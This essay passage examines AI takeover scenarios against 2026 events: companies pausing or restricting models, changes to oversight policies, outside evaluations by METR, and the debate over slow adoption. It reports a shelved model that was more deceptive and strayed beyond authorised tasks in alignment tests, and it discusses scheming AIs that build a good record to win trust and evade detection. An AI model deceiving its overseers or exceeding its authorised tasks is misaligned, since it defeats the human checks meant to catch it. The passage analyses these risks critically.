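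People still have good reasons to check. In the first seven months of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work can look finished and still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. As the agents improve, checks will find fewer mistakes, and Karnofsky's "constant temptation" to drop them should grow. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia describes how this could happen to an individual employee. After the AI has worked reliably for months, the employee gets used to the idea that checking rarely changes anything, but the company still expects them to step in when the system fails.

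### What companies did with bad news

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a warning, and OpenAI responded to it. On 20 July the company shut down the service it used for training agents, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and much of that growth came after the attack.

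In August OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure computers. In the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore slowed work on Astra-class models much more than it slowed the company as a whole.

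Failed tests have also stopped a release. Reuters, following a *Wall Street Journal* report, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* said the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

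Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. In a reply that Zvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

These cases count against the most pessimistic accounts of human behaviour, such as Harms's. But they don't test how a company behaves when the evidence looks good, as it does in most of the takeover stories. Unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed its tests, Alex in Cotra's story passes.

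A model held back from release is still available inside the company, which is where the danger arises in *AI 2027* and Clymer's story. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic pointed out that this would not make them safe.

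### Less confidence, more autonomy

Anthropic's confidence in its models seems to have fallen as its agents took on more work, which counts against the idea that companies loosen control mainly because good behaviour has reassured them. In a February 2026 report, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, during which people relying on the classifier presumably took the lack of alerts as a good sign.

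METR reviewed the August estimate in October. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A judgement of this kind goes out of date as models improve, and they are improving faster. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani describe a further METR report, based on 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that the main reason was AI's contribution to the research. It warned that progress on messier tasks might be slower.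 Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

Company leaders have voiced their worries openly while all this goes on. In September, while METR was collecting its data, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that OpenAI published its account of faster research while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Asking for rules that bind everybody while continuing to speed up is what the competition route predicts. A company may also have commercial reasons for saying that it would slow down if others did.

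Anthropic has loosened one formal check for similar reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Version 3, from 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Zvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that since the company can now change the contents at any time, "the central principle is trust", meaning outsiders' trust in Anthropic rather than Anthropic's trust in its models. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. The committee majority in *AI 2027* reasons similarly about China.

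Some checks have become tighter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and Anthropic could not veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, the fictional company OpenBrain restricts outside scrutiny.

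Outsiders can still lose access to the most important details. In *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the company redacted much of METR's November report and made its work harder to check. He says that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would have helped others go faster too. His argument is reasonable, but it also means that competition limits what outsiders can check.

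People inside the companies disagree about how well the checks work. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. In an essay discussed in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson says that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that new rules will not be enough without a change of culture.

### The argument that adoption will be slow

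Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will be much more cautious than the takeover scenarios suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are costly. In a later guide to the essay, they stressed that a "normal" technology can still be transformative and hard to predict.

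One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors false alarms. They take this as a reason to expect hospitals to be careful. But hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers found its flaws, so the example also supports the worry that institutions rely too readily on a developer's own tests.

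They also expect competition to favour control, because an AI that people can't control properly makes too many errors to be worth much. This gives companies a business reason to supervise AI, which they think will become a growing part of many people's jobs. Anthropic's internal figures fit this prediction. Inc. Russia reports that the share of interactive Claude sessions that staff spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Karnofsky would reply that companies have a business reason to prevent only the errors that somebody notices and that cost the company money.

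In response to the takeover scenario, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI would have to perform reliably in less important decisions long before anyone let it make consequential ones. An AI that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at that stage. This is a good answer to stories in which an AI turns the world into paperclips because it was told to make them.

Narayanan and Kapoor see giving an AI larger tasks after it succeeds at small ones as a safeguard. This is a poor answer to Bostrom, whose researchers follow exactly this procedure and fall into a trap by doing so. Both sides expect people to extend trust this way, but they disagree about whether the AI's record is informative. It is informative if the risk is incompetence, but if the AI is scheming, the record's value depends on whether people can detect deception. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that as an engineering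 problem which developers can work on before and after release. Schoen and colleagues' work partly supports them, since the researchers found covert behaviour and greatly reduced it, but they could not be sure how much of the reduction was genuine.

Evidence from early 2026 mostly supported the view that AI adoption would be slow. About half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's interface were in software engineering, while fields such as customer service, sales and finance accounted for a few per cent each. Anthropic also found that people gave agents less freedom than the agents could handle. If that holds elsewhere, the economy-wide handovers in Christiano's and Critch's scenarios will take longer than we would expect from simply extrapolating from how programmers use agents.

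Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project argued in a reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that many professionals were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve, so formal adoption is a poor guide to how far people rely on AI. They also expected AI research to speed up before the rest of the economy had changed much. The two sides later agreed in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that alignment is unsolved, that AIs should not control critical systems, and that an AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagreed mainly about whether such an AI would arrive soon.

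The scenarios in *AI 2027* and Clymer's story could still happen if most industries adopted AI slowly, because they require only one industry to hand over its work quickly. AI companies are doing this, and they face fewer of the restraints that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on. A hospital that bought a bad sepsis tool could face lawsuits and regulators, whereas an AI company that lets agents help train its next model mostly oversees itself. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.
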